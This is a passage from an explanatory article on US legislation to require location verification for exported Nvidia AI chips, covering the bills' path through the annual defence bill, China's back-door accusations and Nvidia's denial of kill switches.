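Nvidia's announcement less than three weeks later supports Foster on the basic point, since a company cannot easily call location checks infeasible while requiring customers to run them. But the industry association and Foster may have had different tests in mind. Finding a chip is fairly easy when its owner cooperates. Nobody has shown publicly that the method works against a well-funded owner who wants to falsify a chip's location, so "untested" is a fair description of its resistance to deception. Paying independent experts to attack the system before the rules depend on it would be an obvious way to find out.

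The bill is most likely to become law as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. In July 2026 it was one of three chip measures due to go into a package of amendments to the Senate's version, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). Bill Huizenga, the Michigan Republican behind the House bill, offered his own text for the House version of the defence bill, which would have Commerce begin assessing possible mechanisms on the day the law took effect (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). In August three conservative groups urged House leaders to keep all three measures in the final bill, while Semafor reported that the White House opposed the measures.

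The Megaspeed scandal strengthened the supporters' position. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate banking committee, first signalled support for the chip measures, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Lawmakers were still pressing to include the measures in the defence bill, so the deadlines and options in the March version could change again before any of them becomes law.

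### Tracking and back doors

China objected to chip tracking before any law required it. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible security risks in the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and asked whether the H20 had a "back door", a hidden way for outsiders to get in.

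Nvidia denied it. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's chips contained no back doors, kill switches or spyware, and that it should never build any. A kill switch would let someone disable a chip remotely. Reber argued that hackers and hostile governments would eventually find such a feature and use it. He cited the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in the 1990s. It gave officials a way to read users' messages, and researchers soon found flaws in it.

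His argument is strong against kill switches but weaker against location checks. In a delay test, a chip only has to sign a random number and send it back. The test shows the landmark which chip replied and how far away it could be, but doesn't let it read the chip's data or turn the chip off. Nvidia similarly distinguishes control built into the hardware from software that the customer installs, though this distinction is less clear now that some customers must install the software to buy the chips.

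Buyers may still worry that software that reports a chip's location could also report other things or change with the next update. China's warnings also serve its own chipmakers, because a Chinese company that distrusts Nvidia is more likely to buy from Huawei. But the United States has given buyers some reason for suspicion. Reuters reported in August 2025 that American officials had hidden trackers in some shipments of servers that they thought might go to China. Those trackers are separate from the chips and follow the cargo, as satellites followed the BBC China.

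In 1999 American newspapers revealed that US intelligence had used the United Nations inspections in Iraq as cover for eavesdropping on the Iraqi government. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and the revelations damaged their standing with governments that had defended them. Data centre operators in Malaysia or Brazil would have a similar complaint if a location check collected more data than it needed. Nvidia could reduce that risk by publishing the software's code and letting customers see every message it sends.
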